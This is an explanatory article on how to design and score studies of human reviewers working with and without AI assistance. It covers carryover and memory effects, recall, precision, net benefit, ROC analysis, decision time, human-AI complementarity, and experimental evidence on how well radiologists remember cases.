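# Comparing human reviewers with and without AI assistance when a case cannot be used twice

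## Why a reviewer cannot judge the same case afresh twice

Studies of AI assistance test whether people judge better or faster when they can see an AI system's output. Suppose a radiologist must decide whether a chest X-ray shows a nodule, a small round spot that may be an early cancer. We want to compare what the radiologist would decide with and without the AI, but they can judge the X-ray afresh only once. If they read it alone first, they already know it when the AI's marks appear, and if they see the marks first, they cannot undo having seen them.

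A case is one item to judge, such as an X-ray, a code change, a document or a transcript. The reviewer, called the reader in imaging studies, is the person who judges it. The reviewer works alone in the unaided condition, and the same reviewer or another of the same kind works with the AI's output in the aided condition. Researchers score the judgments against a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct, which may come from a biopsy or a panel of experts. The scores include recall (the share of truly positive cases the reviewer flags) and precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive).

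### The answer nobody can observe

The difficulty is older than AI and not peculiar to it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defined the effect of a treatment on a single unit as the difference between two responses, one with the treatment and one without. For the radiologist, the unit is this person facing this X-ray at this moment, and the effect of the AI is

*Y*(aided) − *Y*(unaided).

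Nobody can observe both terms for the same unit. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and described two ways around it.

One approach is to assume that the unit does not change. Anyone who flicks a light switch on and off to see what it does relies on two assumptions, both reasonable for a lamp. Temporal stability means that the response does not depend on when the test takes place. Causal transience means that the earlier exposure and the measurement of its result have no lasting effect on the unit.

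The obvious way to test an AI tool is to have the same people review the same cases without it and then with it. In *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, readers reviewed videos from a camera that the patient swallows, first in the standard way and then again, in random order, with AI software. The two readings were a few weeks to months apart. The difference between the two rounds equals the effect of the AI only if the first round did not affect how the readers performed in the second.

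Holland's other solution is to estimate an average effect over many units instead of the effect on a single unit. Some units get the treatment, others do not, and the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the average effect. This works when treatment is assigned at random, because the groups then differ only by chance in everything else. However, an average may describe a particular reviewer or case badly. An AI that helps a weak reviewer and distracts a strong one can have an average effect near zero.

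### Cases that are gone and cases that are only spoiled

Sometimes neither the original reviewer nor anyone else can judge a case again, because acting on the first decision has changed it. For example, the programmer has fixed the bug, the endoscopist has removed the polyp, or the judge has released the defendant.

Bail is a clear example. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases the arrested person on a signature or demands cash bail. Each case has two potential decisions, the one the judge would make with an algorithm's risk assessment and the one the judge would make without it. Only one can be observed because the hearing takes place once, so the researchers randomly selected the hearings in which the judge received the assessment.

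Bail studies also have an incomplete reference standard. Whether release on a signature would have been a mistake depends on what the person does after such a release, which researchers cannot observe when the judge requires cash bail instead. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision under study determines which cases have a known correct answer. A radiology study with biopsy results for every patient avoids this problem.

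In other settings the case is still available, such as an X-ray in an archive or a contract or transcript on file. The reviewer can judge it again, but the first review will influence the second judgment. This is in some ways more treacherous than having no case to return to, because the data look complete. Every reviewer has two judgments on every case, and nothing in the spreadsheet shows that one influenced the other.

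Studies differ in whether and how they guard against readers remembering a case. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found two studies that used randomisation to keep readers from seeing the same data in both rounds. In four others, readers revised their first answers with the AI's input, without any gap, and four more reported no safeguard against re-reading bias. The remaining studies used a washout, a pause meant to let memory fade, which lasted from one week to six months.

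Recording a case lets reviewers judge it later. They can watch a video of a colonoscopy, for example, long after the polyp is gone. But watching a video is a different task from steering the instrument, so the comparison tests how well reviewers judge the recording and provides only indirect evidence about the procedure.

### How the first round gets into the second

Carryover is any effect of a first encounter with a case, or with the AI, on a later judgment. Its direction depends on the order of the rounds. In the capsule study, the unaided round came first and the aided round second.

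A reviewer who remembers the earlier answer may repeat it, even without being aware of doing so. This makes the two rounds more alike and shrinks the measured effect of the AI, whether it was helping or doing harm. *Memory Effects and Experimental Design* (Haygood and Evans, 2018) describes two readers who interpreted a set of scans and then, within two days, read them again with additional high-resolution images. Both insisted that they had not remembered the cases. The researcher, Maria Kallergi, had them repeat the second task a month later. The first two readings resembled each other, and both differed significantly from the third. Two readers are a small sample, but the result suggests that reviewers' own reports are not enough to rule out an effect of memory.

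Some studies build this anchor into their design. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms with AI after four weeks, with their own first classifications in front of them. The paper therefore describes the result as AI-assisted reassessment rather than an independent aided reading. Memory can also affect judgments less predictably. Haygood and Evans note that a reviewer may try so hard to ignore a remembered answer that they abandon a correct one, or may mistake the case for a different one they remember.

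Remembering where to look usually makes the AI seem more helpful than it is. Haygood, as a reader in a colleague's comparison of two viewing conditions, found two nodules on an X-ray in the second round and was about to move on, but then remembered that this X-ray had three and kept looking until the third turned up. If the second condition had been an AI tool, the comparison would have shown a tie, whereas a fresh reading would have found one fewer nodule with the tool. Knowing where the abnormalities are also saves time, and when the AI-assisted reading comes second, that saving is wrongly attributed to the AI. How often reviewers recognise a case depends heavily on the material and on the delay between readings.

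When the unaided round comes first, memory of the AI's advice cannot affect it. In the reverse order, a reviewer who has seen the AI mark a nodule can remember it in the unaided round, which makes unaided performance look better and the AI less useful. Counterbalancing, the usual remedy for order effects, reintroduces this problem because it varies the order so that each condition comes first equally often. Haygood and Evans consider counterbalancing more important than a time gap. But it cancels carryover only if the carryover is equally strong in both directions, and remembering one's own answer may not have the same effect as remembering a machine's advice.

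Researchers can test for such an imbalance, but the test is not very sensitive. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people completed sessions with and without AI, in random order and 28 days apart, and the analysis detected no carryover (p = 0.554). With so few people, it could have missed a modest effect.

The second-look effect is the change in performance that comes from examining a case again, with or without AI. It can occur even if the reviewer doesn't remember the case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer finds 70 of 100 nodules on a first unaided reading, would find 75 on a second unaided reading, and finds 80 on a second reading with AI. Comparing the first reading with the AI-assisted one would show a gain of ten nodules, but five of those would have come from the second look alone. The second-look effect therefore usually inflates the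 estimate of how much AI improves recall. It can bias the estimate for precision in either direction, since a second look may add false alarms as well as real nodules.

Reviewers also change between rounds in ways unrelated to any particular case. They get better at the task and at using the software, which favours whichever condition comes second. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), participants did the same practical task unassisted, with paper instructions and with an AI agent. The study used all six possible orders and still analysed first attempts separately from repeats, because prior exposure to the task could change performance. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of people working with a language model in cybersecurity, randomised the order for spotting phishing messages but used a fixed order for the harder task of detecting intrusions, partly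 to reduce fatigue. With a fixed order, the effects of practice and AI assistance are mixed, and no analysis can fully separate them.

Tiredness and haste can also distort the comparison. Haygood and Evans cite a reanalysis by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues of six reading studies. In the four studies that had timed each case, readers sped up as a session went on. In sessions of 60 or 100 cases, readers also had either lower recall or higher specificity (the share of truly negative cases left unflagged) on later cases. If the AI-aided cases came at the end of a long session, reviewers would therefore look faster on them, and might look worse at finding positive cases, whatever the AI contributed.

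A large gap between conditions does not rule out an effect of order. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a test in which people judged health claims, the first four with AI and the last four without. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in another. The AI displayed correct answers, so it very probably accounts for much of these drops. But the paper does not treat them as a measure of the AI's effect, because the assisted judgments always came first, and shuffling the claims did not change that.

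Getting used to the AI takes longer than most experiments last. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the tool flagged; by the second year they rejected 12%. A single aided round with new users measures only the start of this adjustment. It may understate the eventual benefit if users learn when to trust the tool, or overstate it if they stop checking.

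Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, divide the total effect of AI assistance at a given time into an immediate effect and a habituation effect. The total effect compares people who have always had assistance with people who have never had it. The immediate effect comes from receiving assistance for the first time at that point, and the habituation effect comes from having had it all along. These two effects can have opposite signs. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it. If that effect is not zero, an unaided round that follows an aided one is a poor baseline even when every case in it is new. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour under repeated exposure.

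Finally, reviewers talk to each other about cases. A reviewer who hears that a scan showed cancer will do better on it in the second round, and when that round uses AI, the improvement will be wrongly attributed to the AI. When separate groups work with and without AI, unaided reviewers can learn from the others what the AI flagged, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups. To prevent this, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a simulation of court review, put the two groups in separate rooms and told neither about the other condition.

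Some of these biases inflate the measured benefit of AI assistance and others reduce it, so the raw result of an unaided-then-aided study is not a safe upper limit on that benefit. A gain of a few points could come mostly from reviewers seeing the case a second time. It could also understate a larger benefit because reviewers stuck to their first answers.

### A test set wears out reviewer by reviewer

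Studies usually give many reviewers the same set of cases, so after one round, none of those reviewers can judge any case in the set afresh. People who did not take part still can. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) used this by having three different readers judge each case, one unaided and two with different AI systems, so that no reader saw the same case twice. But new reviewers have their own strengths and weaknesses, so the study has to separate differences between people from differences between conditions.

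Reviewers can no longer judge a case afresh if they saw it while the study was being prepared. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, advises in its 2022 guidance on computer-assisted detection that the clinicians who establish the reference standard should not also serve as reviewers in the study. It also recommends training reviewers on cases from outside the test set.

Reusing cases can also bias the comparison through the AI. If its developers trained it on the test cases, or kept adjusting it until it did well on them, its advice will be better on those cases than on new ones. This raises the aided score but not the unaided score, and neither a washout period nor a change of reviewers will correct it. If the algorithm has had no further training since the last test, the FDA says that new reviewers who know nothing of the earlier results may be enough. If it has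 had further training, or is a new algorithm, the agency encourages newly collected cases. In companion guidance on testing the algorithm by itself, the FDA acknowledges that such cases are hard to acquire. It suggests that developers who want to reuse old cases draw them at random from a growing pool, limit how often each is used, and log every access.

### Designs that answer the problem

- Every reviewer judges every case in both conditions, with a washout between the rounds and a varied order.
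- The reviewer commits to an answer alone, then sees the AI's output for the same case and may revise the answer.
- Every reviewer works in both conditions but judges each case only once, while other reviewers judge it in the other condition.
- For tasks that people can do only once, such as fixing a bug, chance decides task by task whether they may use AI.
- Chance decides which people, or which live cases, receive the AI's help, and researchers compare the resulting groups.
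- Where an AI system is already in use, researchers reconstruct what people would have decided without it from the records of its deployment.

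## Measuring recall, precision and decision time for a reviewer with AI

In the aided condition, the result to score is the reviewer's final decision after seeing the AI's output. If the AI marks a real nodule and the radiologist dismisses the mark, that counts as a miss. If the AI marks a harmless shadow and the radiologist dismisses the mark, that does not count as a false alarm.

The reference standard sorts the decisions into true positives (positive cases the reviewer flagged), misses (positive cases left unflagged), false alarms (negative cases flagged) and true negatives (negative cases left unflagged). Three measures follow:

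recall = true positives / (true positives + misses)

precision = true positives / (true positives + false alarms)

specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false alarms)

Recall and precision depend on what researchers count as one case. If a radiologist flags an X-ray because of a harmless shadow but overlooks the nodule beside it, the result is correct when scored by patient, even though the radiologist missed the nodule. The FDA advises researchers to set such scoring rules before the study begins.

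In this invented example, a reviewer judges 100 cases, 20 of them positive, and the study design prevents carryover from affecting the comparison.

| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases found (of 20) | 14 | 17 |
| False alarms (among 80 negative cases) | 6 | 11 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Specificity | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that are correct) | 0.88 | 0.86 |
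| F1 (harmonic mean of recall and precision) | 0.70 | 0.71 |

With the AI, the reviewer finds three more positive cases and raises five more false alarms. Accuracy is higher without the AI and F1 is slightly higher with it, because accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, while F1 ignores true negatives. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assessed 32 measures and found that only F1 failed both of their requirements. These were that the correct probabilities should give the best expected score, and that the measure should either be purely statistical or weigh the consequences of errors properly.

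It is better to state the costs openly. In the example, the AI helps if a miss does more harm than 5/3, or about 1.7, false alarms. Net benefit, a measure described in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, puts this into a formula:

net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false alarms/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Here *n* is the number of cases and *p* is the probability of disease at which acting becomes worthwhile. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below, implicitly regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. At a 20% threshold, the reviewer's net benefit is 0.125 alone and 0.143 with AI. The two conditions tie at a threshold of 37.5%, and above it the reviewer does better alone. Reasonable people can choose thresholds on either side of 37.5%. For Van Calster and colleagues' example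 model for ovarian tumours, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds for advanced surgery from 5% to 40%.

### Precision depends on the mix of cases

Recall concerns only the positive cases and specificity only the negative ones. Precision mixes the two groups, so it changes with prevalence even when the reviewer's skill does not:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

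A reviewer with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 has a precision of 0.89 when half the cases are positive, 0.47 when 10% are and 0.07 when 1% are. At 1% prevalence, there are so many negative cases that even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are positive cases.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how much precision can change with prevalence, using an automatic detector that searched share-price data for the moments of official economic announcements. They ran it on three sets of dates in which 100%, 82% and about 10% of the candidates were real announcements. Its precision was 100%, 91% and 18%, respectively. Averaging the first two results would have predicted about 95% for the third set, while the formula, given the detector's recall and false-alarm rate, predicted 17.7%.

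Precision depends on prevalence, so comparing it can be misleading when a study uses different cases in the two conditions, which is one of the main ways to avoid showing a reviewer the same case twice. Suppose 20% of the aided cases are positive but only 10% of the unaided ones, and the reviewer has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 in both conditions. Precision is then 0.67 with AI and 0.47 without it, although the AI has made no difference. If the arms use different cases, the FDA recommends drawing them from the same population. Researchers can also divide positive and negative cases separately, so that both conditions have the same prevalence, or calculate precision for both conditions at one stated prevalence.

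That last step is worth taking even when the two sets match, because the prevalence in the study usually differs from the prevalence in practice. In the worked example, each extra positive case found came with 1.7 extra false alarms. If recall and specificity stayed the same but only 1% of cases were positive, 10,000 cases would bring 15 extra finds and about 619 extra false alarms, or 41 for each find, which could make a tool that looked worthwhile in the test set unusable in a screening clinic.

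### Flagging more cases or telling them apart better

The AI in the example may only have lowered the reviewer's threshold, the degree of suspicion at which they flag a case. Telling the reviewer to flag more freely might have had the same effect without any AI. Or the AI may have improved the reviewer's discrimination, the ability to tell positive cases from negative ones, which lets them find more positive cases for the same number of false alarms.

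Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. It assumes that every case arouses some degree of suspicion, usually more if the case is positive, and that the reviewer flags whatever exceeds the threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of case, the distance between the curves measures discrimination. This distance, d-prime, is

*d′* = *z*(recall) + *z*(specificity),

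where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. In the example *d′* is 1.96 alone and 2.13 with AI. If it had stayed at 1.96 and the reviewer had only lowered the threshold until there were 11 false alarms, they would have found about 16 of the 20 positive cases. So roughly two of the three extra finds come from flagging more readily. The third may reflect better discrimination, but nobody should conclude much from one case.

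The bell curves may also be the wrong shape. Researchers can reduce their reliance on them by having reviewers rate each case, for example from 0 to 100, as well as decide whether to flag it. They can then calculate recall and specificity at every cut-off. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. A reviewer who moves every rating up by ten points flags more cases at a fixed cut-off but has the same area, so a larger area points to better discrimination.

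For the same reason, the area cannot show whether anyone made good decisions. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave the area unchanged, even though doctors following the model would then advise against advanced surgery for women at extremely high risk of cancer. The FDA recommends a summary of the ROC curve as part of the primary analysis, with recall and specificity as secondary measures. It recommends basing those two on an explicit decision, such as whether to call the patient back, rather than on a cut-off that researchers apply to the ratings afterwards. The reviewer can make the decision first and give a matching rating straight after.

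### Test sets with many positive cases change the reviewer

Most laboratory studies use a much higher proportion of positive cases than reviewers see at work, because a set with natural prevalence would need thousands of negative cases to include enough positive ones. The formula for precision can correct for this difference only if recall and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes, and with human reviewers they often change too.

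Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough to keep prevalence at about 1%. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where half the cases were positive. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance.

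The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists in the laboratory knew that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. Whatever the cause, using the same positive-heavy set with and without AI does not remove the problem. An AI tool that recovered half of the reviewers' misses would raise recall by 15 percentage points in the clinic but only 6 in the laboratory, where there were fewer misses to recover.

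Practice cases can shift the threshold too. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran an experiment on a platform where people label images of blood cells for prize money. One in five of the images to be labelled showed a cancerous cell. The labellers also saw images for which they received the correct answer as feedback, and the researchers made either 20% or 50% of these cancerous. Labellers in the 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images but raised more false alarms. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, both experts and novices adjusted their thresholds to the prevalence only when they received feedback, and feedback did not improve their discrimination. A study of AI assistance should therefore use the same mix of practice cases in both conditions,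 or the training could produce a difference that looks like an effect of the AI.

Discrimination may carry over from a test set to real work better than recall or specificity. Evans and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which changing the prevalence did not change the area under the ROC curve. That is a good reason to report the area, but it can't be used alone to determine how many cases reviewers will miss in practice.

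### Decision time

Most cases are quick and a few take very long. In Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, a study of mammograms from more than a million women in England, the median time per woman was 36 seconds and the mean was 69. A handful of slow cases can therefore dominate a comparison of means. The usual remedy is to take the logarithm of each time, average the logarithms in each condition and convert the difference back:

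time ratio = exp(mean log time with AI − mean log time alone)

Decision times with and without AI can be compared using the ratio of their geometric means. Suppose three cases take 20, 40 and 80 seconds alone, and 10, 20 and 160 seconds with AI. The AI has halved the time for two cases and doubled it for the third. The ratio of geometric means is 0.79, a saving of 21%, but the ordinary mean rises from 47 seconds to 63. The ratio describes the typical proportional change, while the ordinary mean determines how many hours of work the department must pay for, so a study that claims AI saves labour should report the ordinary mean too.

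Decision time is the time a reviewer actively spends on a case, but software often records only elapsed time, which includes phone calls and coffee breaks. Researchers need a rule for removing idle periods, chosen in advance and identical in both conditions. They should treat time spent waiting for the AI separately. If the system processed the cases overnight, there is no wait. If reviewers watch a progress bar for 30 seconds, the AI has added 30 seconds to their time on the case, even though they were not judging anything. If they do something else while they wait, active and elapsed time differ, and the study should report both. This problem gets worse when one person runs several AI agents at once.

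The speedup within a session that Haygood and Evans mention is easily large enough to be mistaken for an effect of AI. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reported in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* that time per case fell by 9% to 23%. The change in accuracy varied widely. Recall fell by 41 percentage points over the course of 100 chest CT scans shown at a fixed scrolling speed, but rose by 15 points over the course of 27 mammograms, where specificity also rose by eight points.

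Results from routine work look less alarming than those from these laboratory sessions. In the English data, experts averaged 73.7 seconds per woman at the start of a session and 55.1 seconds by the 200th woman since their last break of at least 20 minutes. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, with no detectable change in the share of cancers they found. Easier cases at the end cannot explain these trends, because two experts read many of the batches in opposite orders and both showed them. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the change to a higher threshold rather than better discrimination. In Norway, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, an analysis of about three million readings, estimated a small drop in recall, from 88.7% at the tenth position in a batch to 87.7% at the sixtieth.

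Researchers can keep these trends out of the comparison by spreading both conditions evenly across each session and recording each case's position for the analysis.

Reviewers' speed also depends on how many positive cases they expect. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* uses two studies in which experienced radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, half of them normal. They spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when told that 30% of the set was abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when told that 73% was. Times measured on a test set with many positive cases may therefore overstate both how long ordinary work takes and how many seconds an AI tool could save.

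A time saving is hard to interpret without the accuracy that came with it, because anyone can go faster by looking less carefully. Resolving extra false alarms can also use up the time saved. If the AI in the worked example cut ten seconds from each case, the reviewer would save about 17 minutes over 100 cases. If each false alarm then took a colleague ten minutes to resolve, the five extra ones would take 50 minutes.

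### Average reviewers and combined decisions

Most studies have several reviewers, and the two ways to turn their decisions into one figure measure different things. Averaging means calculating recall for each reviewer and taking the mean, which estimates how well a typical reviewer does alone or with AI. Pooling means combining the reviewers' decisions on each case, for instance by majority vote, and scoring the result, which measures how well they do as a panel.

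If three reviewers each have a recall of 0.80 and make their errors independently, their average recall is 0.80 but their majority vote has a recall of 0.90. Majority voting can also lower recall. In an experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students classified blood cells, only 10% of which were cancerous. Individually, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because the majority vote is wrong when most people are wrong about a case.

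In a study that compares single unaided reviewers with a pooled result from people and AI, the measured benefit of AI will include the benefit of extra people. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person breaks ties. Across ten datasets, it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who received the AI's advice. But it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and nobody in this arrangement saw the AI's answer before deciding. It may well be a better way to use AI, but its accuracy does not measure how AI assistance affects a reviewer.

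### Why the AI's own score matters

Suppose that the AI in the worked example, working alone, finds 18 of the 20 positive cases with nine false alarms, giving it a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.67. The reviewer's recall rose from 0.70 to 0.85 with the AI's help, but the reviewer with AI still has lower recall and precision than the AI alone. A study with only the unaided and aided conditions would not show this.

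*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, calls it augmentation when people with AI do better than people alone, and synergy when they do better than both people alone and the AI alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) writes the stricter comparison as a formula:

complementarity = team score − the higher of the human score and the AI score

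In the stock-ordering experiment, the human-AI team scored 0.534, which was 0.050 more than the 0.484 scored by the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Few studies collect the scores needed to calculate this gain. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 comparisons of people with and without generative AI, but only 171 included the AI working alone. In those 171, the teams on average did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

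The AI's own answers also help explain a team's result. Berger and colleagues found that when the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. People who respond this way reject most bad advice but also most good advice, so a tool that is usually right will outperform them.

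If the AI finds more positive cases but the reviewer raises fewer false alarms, recall and precision may not show which of the two is better, and the comparison again needs a stated weight for each kind of error. Researchers must also score the same version of the model that reviewers used, at the threshold that determined what they saw. Testing the AI alone is otherwise the easiest of the three conditions to run, because a fixed model can process the same cases again without remembering them.

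## What experiments show about memory for cases

Human reviewers, unlike a fixed model, may remember cases they have judged. A study can show them the same cases again after a pause if they remember few cases, and only briefly. But no practical pause will make the second judgment independent of the first if they remember many cases, or remember them for years.

Most of the evidence comes from recognition tests. People look at a series of images and later see a second series that mixes repeats with new images. For each image, they say whether they have seen it before. When half the images are repeats, guessing gives 50% correct.

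### Memory for pictures

People remember ordinary pictures very well. Haygood and Evans describe an experiment in which Standing (1973) showed people 10,000 pictures for five seconds each. Several days later, the participants could tell old pictures from new ones with 83% accuracy. Brady and colleagues (2008) showed people 2,500 objects over five hours, then asked them to pick the one they had seen from each of a series of pairs. Participants were right 92% of the time when the other object was of a different kind, 88% when it was of the same kind, and 87% when it was the same object in a different state, such as a dining table with one chair pulled out.

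Reviewers may remember cases less well than the people in these experiments, who were trying to memorise what they saw. Reviewers normally are not. In *Early Visual Processing and Perception Processes in Object Discrimination Learning*, people who practised telling images apart formed only weak memories of them. If reviewers did remember cases as well as the people who were memorising, showing them the same case twice would not work.

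The pictures also varied widely, and people remember similar pictures less well. In a study of door photographs by Vogt and Magnussen, cited by Haygood and Evans, recognition fell from 85% to 65% when the researchers removed distinctive details, such as a decorative handle. Evans, Marom and colleagues (2016), in *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?*, found a similar difference with landscapes. Radiologists scored 85% on mixed scenes, including beaches, mountains and cities, while a second group scored 67% on forests alone. Someone who has just looked at 72 forests will find the next one familiar whether or not it was among them, so similarity causes false recognition as well as forgetting.

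### How often experts recognise a case

Chest X-rays resemble one another at least as much as forests do, since each shows two lungs, a heart and the same ribs in shades of grey. Evans and colleagues asked 12 radiologists and 12 people without medical training to memorise 72 chest X-rays, showed them each one for three seconds, and tested them straight afterwards. The radiologists were right 65% of the time and the others 55%. The two groups did not differ significantly on everyday scenes, so the radiologists' modest advantage was specific to X-rays. The radiologists said they had seen 69% of the old X-rays, but also 38% of the new ones.

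In a real reading study, readers look at each case for longer, which should help memory, but they are concentrating on the diagnosis, which should hurt it. Ryan, Haygood and colleagues (2011), in *The "memory effect" for repeated radiologic observations*, came closer to these conditions. They asked 24 radiologists to judge the position of a catheter, a thin tube leading into a large vein, on chest X-rays. One to three days later, the radiologists saw a second set, half of it repeats, and correctly sorted old from new 67% of the time. At the study's two centres, they rated an average of only 2.5 and 4.9 of the 20 repeats as definitely included in the first set, roughly what random use of the six-point scale would have produced, so most of the evidence of memory came from their less confident answers.

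In the newest of these experiments, *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* (2026), Fink, Römer and colleagues also hid their purpose, inviting radiologists to try out an online reporting tool. Each radiologist read ten chest X-rays and came back at least 24 hours later, typically after about 35 hours, to see 12 more, six of them from patients in the first session. The 33 radiologists in the main analysis said they remembered 50% of the repeat patients and 20% of the new ones. The second session used follow-up X-rays of the repeat patients, so identical images might have been easier to recognise. Another 43 radiologists finished both sessions but did not give fully usable answers, which makes the exact percentages less certain.

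In all three experiments, radiologists called X-rays they had already seen familiar about 30 to 34 percentage points more often than new ones, even though the delay ranged from none to a few days and the sets from 10 to 72 images. This suggests that radiologists still remember a good deal about chest X-rays after a day or two.

Readers differ widely in how many cases they remember. In *Diagnostic accuracy of mammography readers and their memory performance have no correlation*, Kok, Pitman and colleagues (2010) had eight radiologists read mammograms over five sessions and say which ones they remembered. Out of 100 repeats, the median reader correctly remembered 10.5, but individual readers ranged from none to 58. A study with only a handful of reviewers could by chance recruit someone who remembers half the test set. Memory had no relation to accuracy, so the researchers could not have identified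 such a reader from the reader's diagnoses.

Evans and colleagues tested 11 radiologists on X-rays of bones and joints from all over the body, a more varied set than the chest X-rays. The radiologists scored 72% when tested immediately. On other images from the same collection, tested 27 to 68 days after they had seen them (50 days on average), they scored 50%, which is what guessing would give. There was no test in between, so the experiment does not show when in those seven weeks they forgot the images. They also saw each image for only three seconds, and reviewers may remember images longer if they have studied them for several minutes.

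Hardesty and colleagues (2005), whose experiment Haygood and Evans describe, tested a much longer delay after ordinary clinical work. They gave four radiologists 33 mammograms, including seven that each of them had reported two to three years earlier. Out of 28 chances to recognise a case, one radiologist recognised one mammogram, and read it differently from the first time.

### What makes a case memorable

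Haygood, a practising radiologist, used a dictation system that sometimes let her reopen an X-ray in the second or so after she had finished reporting it. Several times she dictated a second report on the same image without noticing, usually on a chest X-ray with nothing striking in it. Yet she recognised a forearm X-ray at once after four years and remembered the patient's name. It showed a tumour that needed so much blood that the channel for the artery in the bone had visibly widened.

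The forearm was what memory researchers call a conceptual hook, a feature that a person can name and connect to something they already know. Ryan and colleagues likewise found that radiologists recognised X-rays more accurately if the images showed striking abnormalities or several abnormalities unrelated to the question the radiologists had been asked.

Which features make a case memorable depends on the viewer's expertise. Schill, Wolfe and Brady (2021), in *Relationships between expertise and distinctiveness*, showed mammograms to 32 radiologists and 53 novices, repeating some after three or 30 other images. Radiologists recognised the repeats better than novices overall, and after 30 images they remembered mammograms with a visible cancer better than normal ones. Novices did not show this advantage for cancers. Radiologists showed it only when they could see and locate the cancer, and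 not when the image showed the patient's other, apparently healthy breast.

In an older experiment by Hillard and colleagues (1985), which Haygood and Evans also describe, six senior radiologists correctly classified 71% of abnormal chest X-rays as previously seen or new, but only 48% of normal ones. Five first-year trainees did better on normal X-rays (67%) than on abnormal ones (55%). The groups are tiny, but the pattern fits the idea that experts know well what a normal X-ray looks like and remember departures from it.

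If experts mainly remember positive cases, carryover in a study of AI assistance will distort sensitivity more than specificity. However, abnormal cases are not always easier to remember. In the study by Evans and colleagues, an abnormality made no difference to how well chest X-rays were recognised. In Ryan's experiment, half the catheters were in the wrong vein, which is uncommon in practice and would normally draw a radiologist's attention, but these X-rays were no easier to recognise than the rest. Haygood and Evans suspect that the finding was too common in the set to stand out. They add that it might well have been memorable if it had appeared in only 5% or 10% of cases, but they knew of no one who had tested this. A test set with realistic prevalence could therefore avoid the problems of a set with many positive cases, but still make its few positive cases easier to remember.

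Varied cases are also easier to remember, as the higher memory score for bone and joint cases than for chest cases suggests. Longer viewing helps memory too, because it gives the reviewer more chances to return to an interesting detail. Haygood and Evans still would not cap viewing time just to weaken memory, because a cap changes the task and many studies measure decision time as an outcome.

Researchers could remove memorable cases, and Haygood and Evans advise leaving out images with unusual incidental findings when there are enough others to choose from. But experts cannot reliably judge what their colleagues will remember. Evans and colleagues asked three chest specialists to sort chest X-rays by how easy they would be to recognise, and the ratings had no significant relation to what the other radiologists recognised. Ratings for the more varied bone and joint X-rays did predict recognition,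 though the three raters had taken the memory test three months before. Removing unusual cases may also exclude those on which an AI tool helps most or performs worst.

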